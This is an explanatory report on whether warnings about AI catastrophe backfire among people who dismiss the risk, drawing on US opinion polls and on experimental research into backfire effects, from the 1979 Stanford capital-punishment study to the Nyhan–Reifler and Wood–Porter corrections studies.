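# Do warnings about AI catastrophe backfire on people who dismiss the risk?

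## What would count as a warning backfiring, and on whom?

Since 2023, many AI researchers and some leaders of AI companies have warned that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. In polls, a large share of Americans say this worries them to some degree, while a smaller number regard the idea as hype. Anyone who hopes to warn the people who call it hype needs to know whether a warning weakens that opinion, leaves it unchanged or strengthens it. Persuasion researchers use the term "backfire effect" when a message moves people's beliefs, on average, away from the position it supports, compared with people who did not see it.

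Suppose an insurance clerk thinks companies warn of AI extinction to make their software sound powerful. She puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at 2 in 100. One evening she reads a newspaper article arguing that extinction is likely unless governments step in. Annoyed, she tells her husband that the paper has fallen for a sales pitch. The article has backfired if her estimate is now lower than it would have been that same evening had she watched television instead. Her annoyance alone doesn't show whether it is.

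### Five possible results

Suppose that the article reaches a few thousand people who share the clerk's opinion, and that similar people who never see it put the chance of extinction at 2 in 100 on average. Suppose too that the article adds 5 points to the average among readers who were not dismissive to begin with. With these invented figures, five results are possible:

- Persuasion: the dismissive readers end up at about 7, having moved as far as other readers did.
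- A smaller effect than on others: they end up at 3. They have moved towards concern, though not by much.
- No effect: they end up at 2.
- Dislike of the message without a change of belief: they end up at 2, but they also call the article manipulative, think less of the newspaper and would skip the next piece like it.
- A true reversal: they end up at 1, lower than if they had never seen the article. Only a reversal is a backfire effect.

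Dislike and reversal both produce angry comments under an article, so an editor who reads the comments could easily conclude that the article did harm, even if readers only disliked it. A smaller effect on dismissive readers can also be mistaken for backfire. If they go from 2 to 3 while everybody else goes from 20 to 25, the gap between the two groups widens from 18 points to 22. A reporter might well say the article drove people apart, although both groups moved in the intended direction.

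Reports of message tests often leave several of these results open. Engagious (2026), a consultancy that tests political messages, told respondents that they should worry about catastrophic AI risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found the argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not find it convincing. This rules out full persuasion of the conservatives, but only a comparison with conservatives who never saw the argument could show whether the result was a weak effect, no effect, irritation or a reversal. Engagious also found that respondents backed six policies, including a compulsory "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Belief in the risk and support for policies to address it are therefore separate outcomes, and a message could fail to persuade people of the risk without reducing their support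 for the policy.

### Random assignment and the treatment effect

Nobody can observe the article's effect on the clerk alone, because she cannot both read it and not read it on the same evening. Researchers instead compare groups. They randomly assign each person to see the warning (the treatment group) or to see something unrelated or nothing at all (the control group). Random assignment makes the groups similar, apart from chance differences, in age, politics, temperament and how much AI news they have already read. Both groups also live through the same events during the study. The treatment effect is the difference between their average answers afterwards.

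For a backfire among dismissive people, the researcher needs that difference within the dismissive group:

effect on the dismissive = (average belief of dismissive people who saw the warning) − (average belief of dismissive people who did not)

If the averages are 1.4 and 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 100, the effect is −0.6, and the minus sign is what the word backfire refers to. In the notation that statisticians use, Y(1) is the answer a person would give after the warning, Y(0) is the answer the same person would give without it, and D = 1 marks a person who was dismissive at the start. A backfire then means that

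E[ Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1 ] < 0,

where E stands for the average and the upright bar means "among people for whom". The effect on the whole sample can be positive while this quantity is negative, since dismissive people are a minority and the others may have moved a good deal. An average also says little about any one reader. An effect of zero could mean that nobody moved, or that as many people hardened as softened.

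Researchers have to record who is dismissive before anyone sees the message. If they ask only afterwards, the warning will already have moved the most persuadable people out of the dismissive group. Those who remain will seem more dismissive than their counterparts in the control group, even if the warning made no one more dismissive.

A small experiment in an April 2023 opinion poll illustrates the method. The polling firm YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, randomly assigning each person one of three wordings. The first was a bare question. The second mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause and cited their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". The third added a reply from critics, who said that the leaders' letter overstated the risks. Support for a pause was 57% with the bare question,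 61% with the leaders' warning and 60% with both sides. Opposition was 22%, 19% and 20%. The treatment effect of the warning was 4 points more support and 3 points less opposition. With only about 330 people per wording, chance could easily produce gaps of that size, and YouGov concluded that the wording had made little difference.

A few days earlier, YouGov had asked a different sample the version with the leaders' warning, and 69% had supported a pause, compared with 61% the second time. Comparing the 69% with the 57% for the bare question would therefore have overstated the warning's effect. Most of that 12-point gap came from something else, perhaps the date, the sample or the preceding questions. Random assignment removes that kind of error, but these figures still don't show how dismissive people responded, because they are averages over all respondents. If one respondent in ten was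 dismissive and support among them fell by 5 points, that would lower total support by only half a point.

### How many people dismiss the risk

In this report, a dismissive respondent is someone who rates AI catastrophe as impossible or extremely unlikely before seeing any message, or who calls the fear of it hype. The term describes a survey answer, whether or not that answer is right. Pollsters rarely offer exactly that option, so estimates of the group's size depend on the nearest answer available.

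One of the most recent polls also found the smallest share of people who deny the risk. The firm Public First polled Americans online for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, during a week of public argument over two Anthropic employees who had put the chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years at 10%. Most coverage, including Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), focused on the alarmed majority. The detailed figures appear in a Chinese-language report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026). About 78% saw at least some risk that AI would destroy humanity, including 15% who thought the risk small. Only 7% denied the danger, and the rest could not answer.

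Other pollsters ask how concerned people are. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 11% of adults were "not concerned at all" that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and another 14% were "not so concerned". Between 31 March and 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 citizens how concerned they were that AI might wipe out humanity. In response, 16% said they were "not at all concerned", 22% "not very concerned" and 18% "not sure".

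Concern is an imperfect measure of belief. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* objected that YouGov's question is ambiguous because it mixes how likely people think the outcome is with how much it worries them. An eighty-year-old might think extinction by 2100 is quite possible but not worry about it. Asking about likelihood separately is clearer, and YouGov did so in the April 2023 poll with the three wordings. It first asked how likely it was that AI would end the human race, and 10% chose "impossible". It then asked only the other respondents how concerned they were.

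Together, these answers put the strictly dismissive at between 7% and 16% of American adults. Looser questions make the group look far bigger. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a June 2023 survey by the psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, in which most of the 402 participants disagreed with the statement "I worry that AI will take over the world". But plenty of people who think a takeover is possible would also disagree with that statement. At 7% to 16%, a survey of 1,000 people will contain roughly 70 to 160 dismissive ones. Splitting them between treatment and control leaves groups so small that their averages are unsteady.

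Less is known about who these people are, because the published breakdowns mostly describe the concerned. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Frequent users of AI tools were also more concerned than people who never used them, at 63% against 37%. In a YouGov survey from the end of 2024, reported by MarketingProfs, 36% of all adults were concerned, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. So the unconcerned seem to have been older than average and less familiar with the technology, rather than jaded insiders. Some of them are calm about extinction in general. In the April 2023 poll, 17% of respondents were not even somewhat concerned about any of nine possible causes, including nuclear weapons, so a warning about AI would have to overcome their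 general temperament more than an opinion about AI.

Views of AI risk have also begun to differ by party. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious.

### Why people disagree

The insurance clerk's reason, that the warnings are marketing, is one of several, and in 2023 it was apparently not common. The evidence comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studied reactions to a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In its first survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample whether they agreed and why, and 31.2% disagreed.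 It sorted the explanations of those who disagreed by theme, and one explanation could count under several themes.

| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

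Many who named other priorities meant climate change, and younger people gave this reason more often than older ones (43.3% against 27.8%). Those who thought AI was not a threat yet tended to judge by the products they knew. One, for example, could not get Siri to take down a text message properly. Rethink Priorities had no theme for commercial motives or for distrust of the people giving the warning, although some respondents called the risk overblown or exaggerated.

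The statement's wording probably affected these answers. It makes a claim about priorities and names two other threats, so people may argue about which threat matters most. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5% could reject the statement because nuclear war seems worse, without dismissing the AI risk. The 26% and the 31.2% therefore overstate the size of the dismissive group. Rethink Priorities suggested that comparisons with other major threats might provoke a backlash, but said its data did not show this. It had no group that read a version of the statement without the comparison.

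The explanations and the later polls involve three kinds of doubt, which call for different evidence. Some people doubt that AI is or will be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. In a YouGov poll from spring 2026, 14% thought it "not likely at all" that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people, and 13% thought it not very likely. People with this doubt can still be worried about AI. In an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo, reported by Android Central, 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence", and more than half thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. Those shares add up to more than 110%, so at least one person in ten held both opinions. Perhaps they were thinking of weapons or human misuse.

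Far more people distrust the speakers than dismiss the risk. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that about six in ten adults were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. But 73% of Quinnipiac's respondents were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% were both concerned and distrustful. A person who distrusts AI executives may conclude that their warnings are a sales pitch, as the clerk does, or that such people should not be building AI.

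People who rank other problems higher may still fully accept the risk from AI. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. About 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. When YouGov (2025) asked people to choose likely causes of human extinction, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 16% AI. They could choose at most three, so those who left out AI did not necessarily think it was impossible.

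An article full of examples of what AI can now do may address doubts about AI's power, but it hardly addresses the suspicion that companies like to advertise that power. A study that pools readers with these different objections into one group of sceptics could find an average effect near zero, even if the article persuaded one kind of reader and annoyed another into dismissing the risk more firmly.

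### The same question in 2023 and 2026

YouGov has repeated its question about the end of the human race for three years. The first wave, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), covered 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023. Here it is beside the spring 2026 wave.

| Answer | April 2023 | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 19% | 18% |
| Somewhat concerned | 27% | 27% |
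| Not very concerned | 23% | 22% |
| Not at all concerned | 17% | 16% |
| Not sure | 13% | 18% |

No answer expressing a view moved by more than a point, well within the 2026 survey's margin of error of 3.8 points. Answers varied more in the years between. "Not at all concerned" had risen to 23% in YouGov's November 2023 survey of 1,989 adults. The share who were very or somewhat concerned fell to 36% at the end of 2024, was 37% in March 2025 and was back at 43% that June, according to YouGov (2025).

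These figures can't show whether warnings backfired, because everyone in the country lived through the same warnings, new products and news, and no control group went without the warnings. The share of people who were "not at all concerned" had grown by 6 points by November 2023, after the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May, and had shrunk again by 2026, but neither change isolates the effect of warnings. Suppose that 17 of every 100 adults were dismissive in 2023. Over three years, warnings and events win over five of them, while the other twelve become surer of their view because of the warnings. Another four people, irritated by the warnings, join them. The count falls from 17 to 16, even though the warnings hardened sixteen people. The poll would show the same fall if the warnings hardened nobody and one person in a hundred changed their mind after using a chatbot. Even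 a steep fall wouldn't rule out backfire, since impressive new systems could lower the share by 10 points while warnings raised it by 4. The poll also can't detect hardening among people who already say "not at all concerned", because there is no lower answer for them to give.

A steady total can also hide groups that diverge. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with September 2026. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. The conservative result could mean that warnings had no effect. It could equally mean that warnings raised conservatives' concern a little while something else, such as the example of politicians they trust, lowered it by as much, or that some conservatives became more dismissive while others became less so. Interviewing the same people each time would show whose views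 had changed, but not why, since by 2026 almost everyone had heard a warning of some kind.

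## Where did the idea of a backfire effect come from?

The belief that contrary evidence hardens people's opinions comes in large part from an experiment with 48 students at Stanford University. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, picked 24 students who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it, all with strong and consistent views. Every student read about two studies that the researchers had invented, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not.

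For each study, the students first saw a card with only the result and rated how much it had changed their views, on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read about the method, critics' objections and the replies to them, judged how well the study was done, and rated the change in their views again.

*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) reprints the figures. After reading the result cards, both camps reported moving in the direction of the evidence. Opponents of the death penalty, for example, reported moving 0.4 points in its favour after the result that supported it. The camps split only after reading the details and criticisms. Opponents then said the same study had left them 0.9 points more opposed, and supporters said the unfavourable study had left them 0.7 points more in favour. Across both studies, supporters reported moving 1.5 points in favour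 and opponents 1.7 points against.

These figures are the students' own estimates of how much their views had changed, and people are bad at estimating this. Before Alabama's 2017 Senate election, a pollster asked voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% said more likely. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, think these voters meant that they supported him anyway. People asked how their opinion has changed often report their current opinion instead. Graham and Coppock compared such answers with randomised experiments on the same information. In 12 of 20 comparisons, the self-reports pointed in the opposite direction from the experiment. The later *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)* keeps this count.

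The Stanford students may have done the same thing. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, found a split over capital punishment when they asked people how much their opinions had changed, but not when they measured those opinions before and after the reading. On affirmative action, even the self-reports showed no split. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence only infrequently makes moderate opinions extreme.

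The 1979 experiment also had no control group, since all 48 students read both studies. Each student read one study that agreed with him, so an opponent who really did become more opposed could have been persuaded by that study. The students' judgements of quality are firmer evidence. Supporters rated the favourable study 3.1 points higher for how well it was done, while opponents rated the unfavourable one 1.8 points higher. But a reader who thinks a study is poor can still move a little towards its conclusion.

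### The weapons experiment of 2005

Guess and Coppock trace the first mention of an apparent backfire effect to a 1944 book by Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet, who remarked in passing on "several boomerangs" among people who resented what they had read or heard. The term "backfire effect" became well known through *When Corrections Fail* (2010) by the political scientists Nyhan and Reifler, who, unlike the 1944 researchers, assigned people at random.

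In autumn 2005 they recruited 130 undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest, who took part online for course credit. Each student read a mock Associated Press report of a campaign stop in October 2004, where President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war by speaking of a "real risk" that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. For some students, chosen at random, the article also described a CIA report concluding that Iraq had neither stockpiles of banned weapons nor a programme to make them when American troops invaded. The other students read the article without this correction.

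All of them then rated a statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement was that Iraq had an active weapons programme and large stockpiles just before the invasion, but that Saddam Hussein hid or destroyed the weapons before American forces arrived. Nyhan and Reifler counted agreement as a misperception because the best available evidence contradicted the statement.

Across all 130 students, the correction made no clear difference. Nyhan and Reifler had expected the effect to depend on politics, so they fitted an equation with an interaction, a term that lets the effect of the correction vary with the reader's ideology. They scored ideology from −3 (very liberal) through 0 (centrist) to 3 (very conservative), and their estimates give

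effect of the correction = 0.240 + 0.359 × ideology.

The estimated effect on belief in the weapons was −0.84 points for a very liberal student and +1.32 points for a very conservative one. It was statistically significant for students to the right of centre, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce an effect so large.

The study became famous for its simpler percentages. Among conservatives, 32% of those who read no correction agreed with the statement, compared with 64% of those who read one. Among everyone else, agreement fell from 22% to 13%. Many accounts give 34% instead of 32%, a figure that comes from a Washington Post article about an unpublished draft. Nyhan quoted the article on his website during the 2008 presidential campaign, in *Corrections research in Washington Post*. In the article, Reifler was already applying the unpublished finding to the campaign, warning that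 committed Republicans who saw corrections of Sarah Palin's claim to have opposed a wasteful bridge project might believe the claim even more strongly.

Only 33 of the students were conservatives. The two percentages fit only two ways of dividing them: 6 of 19 versus 9 of 14, or 7 of 22 versus 7 of 11. If three of the conservatives who read the correction had answered differently, most of the gap would have disappeared. On its own, a gap this size between such small groups is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The significant result came from the equation, which uses all 130 students. It assumes that the effect changes by the same amount with each step from left to right, so the liberals' answers helped determine the estimate for conservatives.

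### Three more corrections in 2006

In spring 2006 Nyhan and Reifler ran three more experiments, this time with 197 students. They repeated the weapons test in a modified form and added two other claims. Bush had said that his tax cuts helped increase government revenue, and the 2004 Democratic candidates, John Kerry and John Edwards, had suggested that Bush had banned stem cell research. The table shows the effect of each correction in points on the five-point scale, calculated from the published estimates. A plus sign means more belief in the disputed claim.

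| Correction | Very liberal | Centrist | Very conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi weapons, 2005 | −0.84 | +0.24 | +1.32 |
| Iraqi weapons, 2006 | +0.62 | −0.16 | −0.93 |
| Tax cuts, 2006 | −0.45 | +0.15 | +0.74 |
| Stem cells, 2006 | +0.10 | −0.40 | −0.89 |

The tax-cut correction produced the second backfire. It explained that revenue had fallen from $2 trillion in 2000 to $1.8 trillion in 2003 and had recovered only slightly since. Among conservatives, 36% of those who did not see the correction agreed that the tax cuts had increased revenue, compared with 67% of those who did. Among other students, the figures were 31% and 28%. This result is based on 60 conservatives, nearly twice as many as in 2005. However, the start of the correction mentioned "recent increases" in revenue, which some conservatives may have read as support for Bush's claim.

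Readers of the stem-cell correction learned that Bush had limited only federal funding and had left private research alone. Centrists and conservatives who read it became less likely to believe that he had banned stem-cell research. The correction hardly changed the beliefs of liberals, who most wanted to believe the claim, but it didn't backfire by making them believe it more.

The second weapons experiment had the opposite result from the first. Conservatives who read the correction believed in the weapons less than those who did not. Nyhan and Reifler offered several possible reasons. The Bush administration had been moving away from weapons as its justification for the war, and polls showed that fewer conservatives now called Iraq the country's most important issue. The researchers had also simplified the statement by removing any mention of hiding or destroying the weapons, which may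 have left less room for objections.

They then looked at the students who did name Iraq as the most important issue. Among the eight conservatives in that group, the correction had no clear effect, though the estimate leaned towards backfire. Nyhan and Reifler wrote that this analysis pushed the data to the limit. It also seemed to show a backfire among liberals who cared less about Iraq, which their theory did not predict and which, they noted, the raw answers did not clearly show. This mismatch is a reason for caution about the 2005 result too, because a similar equation produced it.

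Another correction, mentioned in a footnote, addressed a claim in Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11* and had no significant effect. In all, two of the five corrections backfired, both times among conservative students reading about a claim by a president many of them presumably supported. Later studies with far more people rarely reproduced the backfire.

### Do counterarguments explain a reversal?

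Nyhan and Reifler thought that the conservatives had argued themselves into a stronger belief. Suppose a supporter of the war reads that Iraq had no weapons. The news threatens his politics, so he looks for objections, such as that the CIA has been wrong before or that trucks could have carried the weapons over the border. Adding these objections to his original reasons gives him "more attitudinally congruent information in mind than before", a phrase Nyhan and Reifler take from the political scientists Milton Lodge and Charles Taber. When a researcher asks what he believes, he answers more firmly than he would have without the correction. Psychologists later called this kind of reversal a worldview backfire, because it is supposed to begin with a threat to a person's politics or identity.

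Suppose, for illustration, that the man starts with three reasons to believe in the weapons and one reason not to. The correction gives him a second reason not to, and he thinks of two new objections to it, which leaves him with five reasons to believe and two not to. If his belief depends on the difference between those numbers, the correction has backfired, because the difference has grown from two to three. If it depends on the share of reasons that favor believing, the correction has persuaded him a little, because that share has fallen from 75% to 71%. With only one new objection, the difference would have stayed at two and the share would have fallen further. Counterarguing can therefore explain why a message fails much more easily than why it backfires.

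The experiments provide little direct evidence for the chain. Nyhan and Reifler recorded the students' ideology but did not ask whether the article made them feel threatened or angry. In 2005 they tested one kind of threat by asking some students to write about their own death before reading the article. Earlier research had suggested that thoughts of death make people defend their worldview more strongly. The exercise neither raised belief in the weapons significantly nor changed the effect of the correction.

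Nyhan and Reifler did not ask students to list their thoughts either, so the counterarguments are inferred from the final answers. Other laboratories have better evidence that people produce counterarguments. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer scrutinising arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found much the same with arguments about affirmative action and gun control. If resistance depended on how many objections people could draw on, students who knew more about politics might have resisted the corrections more. Nyhan and Reifler found no such pattern, although they had not predicted one, since knowledge can also help a reader recognise a sound correction.

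Even a thorough refutation can leave a person's opinion unchanged. Taber and Lodge did report that opinions became more extreme, especially among people who already held the strongest views. But their participants read arguments on both sides, so the arguments they agreed with could have caused some of this shift.

The conservatives' answers in 2005 also may not have reflected what they believed about the weapons. Nyhan and Reifler asked some students whether Bush had been right to invade. Among conservatives who had not read the correction, the correlation between approving of the invasion and believing the weapons had existed was 0.41, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match. Among those who had read it, the correlation was 0.72. The correction may have strengthened their belief, as the theory holds, or it may have prompted supporters of the war to defend it through their answers about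 the weapons, much as Moore's voters seem to have used the pollster's question to defend him. These correlations come from a small group, since only 65 students in the whole experiment answered the question about the invasion. In 2006 the correlation was lower with the correction (0.10) than without it (0.54).

Nyhan and Reifler also considered whether conservatives simply distrusted the press. They argued that readers who distrust a newspaper should ignore its correction and keep their beliefs unchanged, so distrust alone cannot easily explain why a correction would have the opposite effect. In 2006 they randomly attributed the articles to the New York Times or Fox News. The name made no significant difference, though they conceded that a title at the top of a page might have been too subtle. If their argument is right, people who take an AI company's warning for a sales pitch should ignore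 it rather than become surer that the danger is hype.

### The flu-vaccine flyer

A second explanation of backfire came from research on memory and doesn't involve politics. The psychologists Ian Skurnik, Carolyn Yoon and Norbert Schwarz gave people a flyer that set "myths" about the flu vaccine beside "facts". According to Cameron and colleagues (2013), it was an earlier version of a flyer from the American public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) report in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* that thirty minutes later, participants remembered a substantial share of the myths as facts and had more negative attitudes to the vaccine than people who had not seen the flyer.

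The proposed cause is that a correction has to repeat the false claim to deny it. For example, a statement that the flu vaccine does not cause flu still puts "vaccine" next to "cause flu". A reader may later forget the denial but still find the claim familiar, and people tend to take familiar claims for true. Perhaps they assume that a claim they have heard before is widely believed, or perhaps a claim feels true because it comes to mind easily. When a correction strengthens belief in the false claim in this way, the result is called a familiarity backfire, and it could happen to a reader who had no prior opinion to defend.

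Skurnik and his two colleagues never published the study. It became known largely through a book chapter they wrote with Lawrence Sanna, *Metacognitive Experiences and the Intricacies of Setting People Straight* (Schwarz, Sanna and colleagues, 2007). Guides for teachers, journalists and science communicators later advised against repeating a myth when correcting it. Yet Ecker and colleagues call the flyer study the only clear demonstration of the effect.

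However, the study did not show that the memory errors caused the worse attitudes. A list of myths might also lead readers to think that many people have doubts about the vaccine. In a related experiment that Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz did publish, with Denise Park, repeated corrections led to more memory errors than single ones, but only among older adults and only after three days. That experiment had no control group, so it could not test for backfire.

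Familiarity would mostly help warnings about AI. An article that repeats that AI could kill everyone makes that idea more familiar, which should make it slightly easier to believe. The article could backfire if it spent several paragraphs denying that talk of extinction is a marketing trick, and a reader later remembered only the claim that it is one.

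## What did the large replications find?

The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter set out to extend research on the backfire effect. They expected to learn which issues made corrections backfire among liberals and which among conservatives. Instead, *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2016) reported five experiments on 52 issues, with more than 10,100 people, compared with 130 students in Nyhan and Reifler's first experiment. No correction backfired in any of the five.

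### Fifty-two corrections

In each experiment, people read a misleading statement by an American politician, and a randomly chosen group also read a correction. Everyone then rated how far they agreed with the misleading claim. The politicians came from both main parties, and the topics ranged from gun violence to crimes by undocumented immigrants. According to *The backfire effect* (Sippitt, 2019), a review for the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, some corrections were mild, such as a note that killings of police officers had been falling for decades, while others called a claim "plainly false".

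Wood and Porter chose issues on which they expected people to resist correction. Wood told the American journalism institute Poynter (2016) that they had picked the most controversial politicians and statements and had run experiments at the height of the presidential primaries. They also corrected claims that politicians had only implied, because they thought this was the easiest way to provoke a politician's supporters. For example, Hillary Clinton had spoken of an "epidemic of gun violence" although, Wood said, gun violence had halved over twenty years. Critics often pointed to this example, in which Clinton said nothing literally false. Wood replied that they had tested corrections of literal claims separately and that people responded the same way.

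Wood and Porter tested corrections on 52 issues. The corrections clearly moved liberals towards the facts on 85% of the issues, moderates on 96% and conservatives on 83%, according to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018). On the remaining issues, the group showed no clear movement in either direction. Testing three groups on 52 issues gave 156 opportunities for a backfire. If the corrections had done nothing, chance should have produced about four statistically significant reversals, but Wood and Porter found none.

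The corrections did not bring liberals and conservatives into agreement, and on most issues people's politics still affected which claims they believed. Wood told Poynter that people were especially happy to accept a correction when it let them contradict the other side.

One of the issues Wood and Porter tested was the weapons in Iraq. They asked some people about the 2005 statement, with its clause about Saddam Hussein hiding or destroying the weapons, and others about a simpler statement that American forces "did not find weapons of mass destruction" after the invasion. With the original wording, the correction produced no detectable change. With the simpler wording, liberals moved towards the correction and conservatives did not. An earlier draft, which covered 36 issues and 8,100 people, reported one backfire, on the original wording, but the final version reports none on either wording.

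Wood and Porter suspected that the longer statement left more room for dispute, or that people found it hard to follow. They also varied the wording of six other claims. Complicated wording weakened the corrections among conservatives but never reversed them.

None of this proves that the students' answers in 2005 were a fluke. Wood and Porter asked about the weapons more than ten years later, when the war was no longer the main argument in American politics. Porter told Poynter that Iraq might have been unusually, or even uniquely, capable of producing backfire. If so, the result is weak evidence about other subjects.

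Four of the five experiments relied on workers from Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small paid tasks. Few of these workers are conservative, and some answer so many surveys that they may guess what researchers hope to find. In the fifth experiment, Wood and Porter compared 1,000 of these workers with 1,000 people from a nationally representative sample. The two groups responded similarly, though centrists on Mechanical Turk were slightly more responsive.

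### A test during the 2016 campaign

Nyhan and Reifler welcomed the challenge to their work and joined Wood and Porter for the next study. Donald Trump had said in his speech accepting the Republican nomination that violent crime had increased substantially. Several weeks later, the four researchers showed an article about the speech to about 3,000 Mechanical Turk workers and a representative sample of 1,200 people. Some versions added FBI statistics showing a long fall in violent crime.

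Nyhan wrote during the campaign that 77% of Trump's supporters who saw no correction believed crime had risen over the previous ten years, compared with 45% of those who saw one. Among Clinton's supporters, the figures were 43% and 32%. Yet Sippitt reports that Trump's supporters rated the article as less accurate and less fair when it contained the correction.

The researchers also tried versions in which Paul Manafort, who had managed Trump's campaign, questioned the statistics or suggested that the FBI favoured Clinton. There was some evidence that his remarks weakened the correction's effect on Trump's supporters. The correction did not change people's opinion of Trump in any of the versions.

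One other study did find a backfire in a fairly large sample. In 2012 Nyhan, Reifler and Peter Ubel tested a correction of Sarah Palin's claim that Barack Obama's health reform would create "death panels", in which officials would decide whether a patient's care should continue. Among about 900 people, the correction backfired only for Palin's supporters who knew a lot about politics. A reversal in one subgroup may be due to chance, but according to the theory, these people had the strongest motive to argue back and the most knowledge to draw on.

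### Arguments against people's policy views

Warnings about AI usually argue for a conclusion, and often for a policy, so they are closer to what Guess and Coppock tested than to fact-checks, which identify false claims. In three experiments, Guess and Coppock gave people evidence or arguments about gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. They had recorded everyone's opinions in an earlier survey, so they could look separately at the people who started out opposed.

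Guess and Coppock ran the gun-control experiment on a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans in June 2016, less than three weeks after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida. Some participants saw graphs from an academic article that the researchers had invented, in which states with stricter gun laws had fewer gun deaths and assaults. Others saw graphs with the opposite pattern, and a control group saw neither.

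In the second experiment, 1,169 Mechanical Turk workers each watched two short videos. Most saw two videos in favour of a higher minimum wage, two against it, or one of each. The speakers included the video blogger John Green and Robert Reich, a former labour secretary. A smaller group watched neutral videos about wage law.

The third experiment updated the death-penalty materials from the 1979 Stanford study and added the comparison groups that study had lacked. The 686 participants, all with clear and consistent views, read two invented research reports. Each report found that the death penalty reduced crime, that it increased crime, or that the data were inconclusive. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020), British Journal of Political Science 50(4)* gives the participant count and corrects several published figures without changing the conclusions.

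The table shows how people who began as opponents responded to material that contradicted their views. A plus sign means they moved towards the message. The margins of error are approximately 95%, calculated from the published standard errors.

| What opponents saw | Number of opponents | Outcome | Effect | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for stricter gun laws | 724 | Share supporting stricter laws | +2 points | ±8 points |
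| Two videos for a higher minimum wage | 343 | Preferred hourly minimum | +$0.60 | ±$0.65 |
| Two videos for a higher minimum wage | 343 | Support for a rise, from 1 to 7 | +0.77 | ±0.41 |
| Two reports that executions reduce crime | 395 | Support for the death penalty, from 1 to 7 | +0.15 | ±0.24 |
| Two reports that executions reduce crime | 395 | Belief that it reduces crime, from 1 to 7 | +0.62 | ±0.35 |

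All five estimates are in the direction the message argued for, but only two are clearly different from zero. The gun-control estimate is compatible with anything from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 10, so a modest backfire remains possible. The minimum-wage videos had a much clearer effect on support for raising the wage, although the "opponents" in that experiment included some people who placed themselves at the middle of the scale.

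The comparison groups differ too. The gun-control estimate compares people who saw the graphs with people who saw none. The other estimates compare people who saw two items on one side with people who saw one on each side. The published estimates imply that two favourable videos raised opponents' preferred wage by $1.20, and their support for a rise by 0.43 points, compared with the neutral videos. Everyone in the death-penalty experiment read something. Opponents who read two favourable reports were 0.21 points more supportive, and scored 0.92 points higher on belief in deterrence, than those who read two inconclusive ones. These comparison groups were small, but they show no sign of a reversal either.

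Guess and Coppock also looked at people who began in favour and at messages on the other side. In 23 of their 24 main estimates, people's views moved in the direction of the message. In the one exception, evidence against gun control moved its supporters only 0.04 points further in favour of it on an index of policy views, with a standard error of 0.06.

Theories of backfire predict it among people who hold extreme views or care deeply about an issue. In their online appendix, Guess and Coppock divided participants by extremity, importance, consistency and party. They found one apparent backfire, among people who said that gun control was not important to them. It was significant only by a loose standard, and it disappeared when they corrected for the number of tests. The 1,274 people who cared most about the issue showed no clear response in either direction. The analysis of extreme views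 is less useful for judging how dismissive people might respond, because it combines strong opponents with strong supporters.

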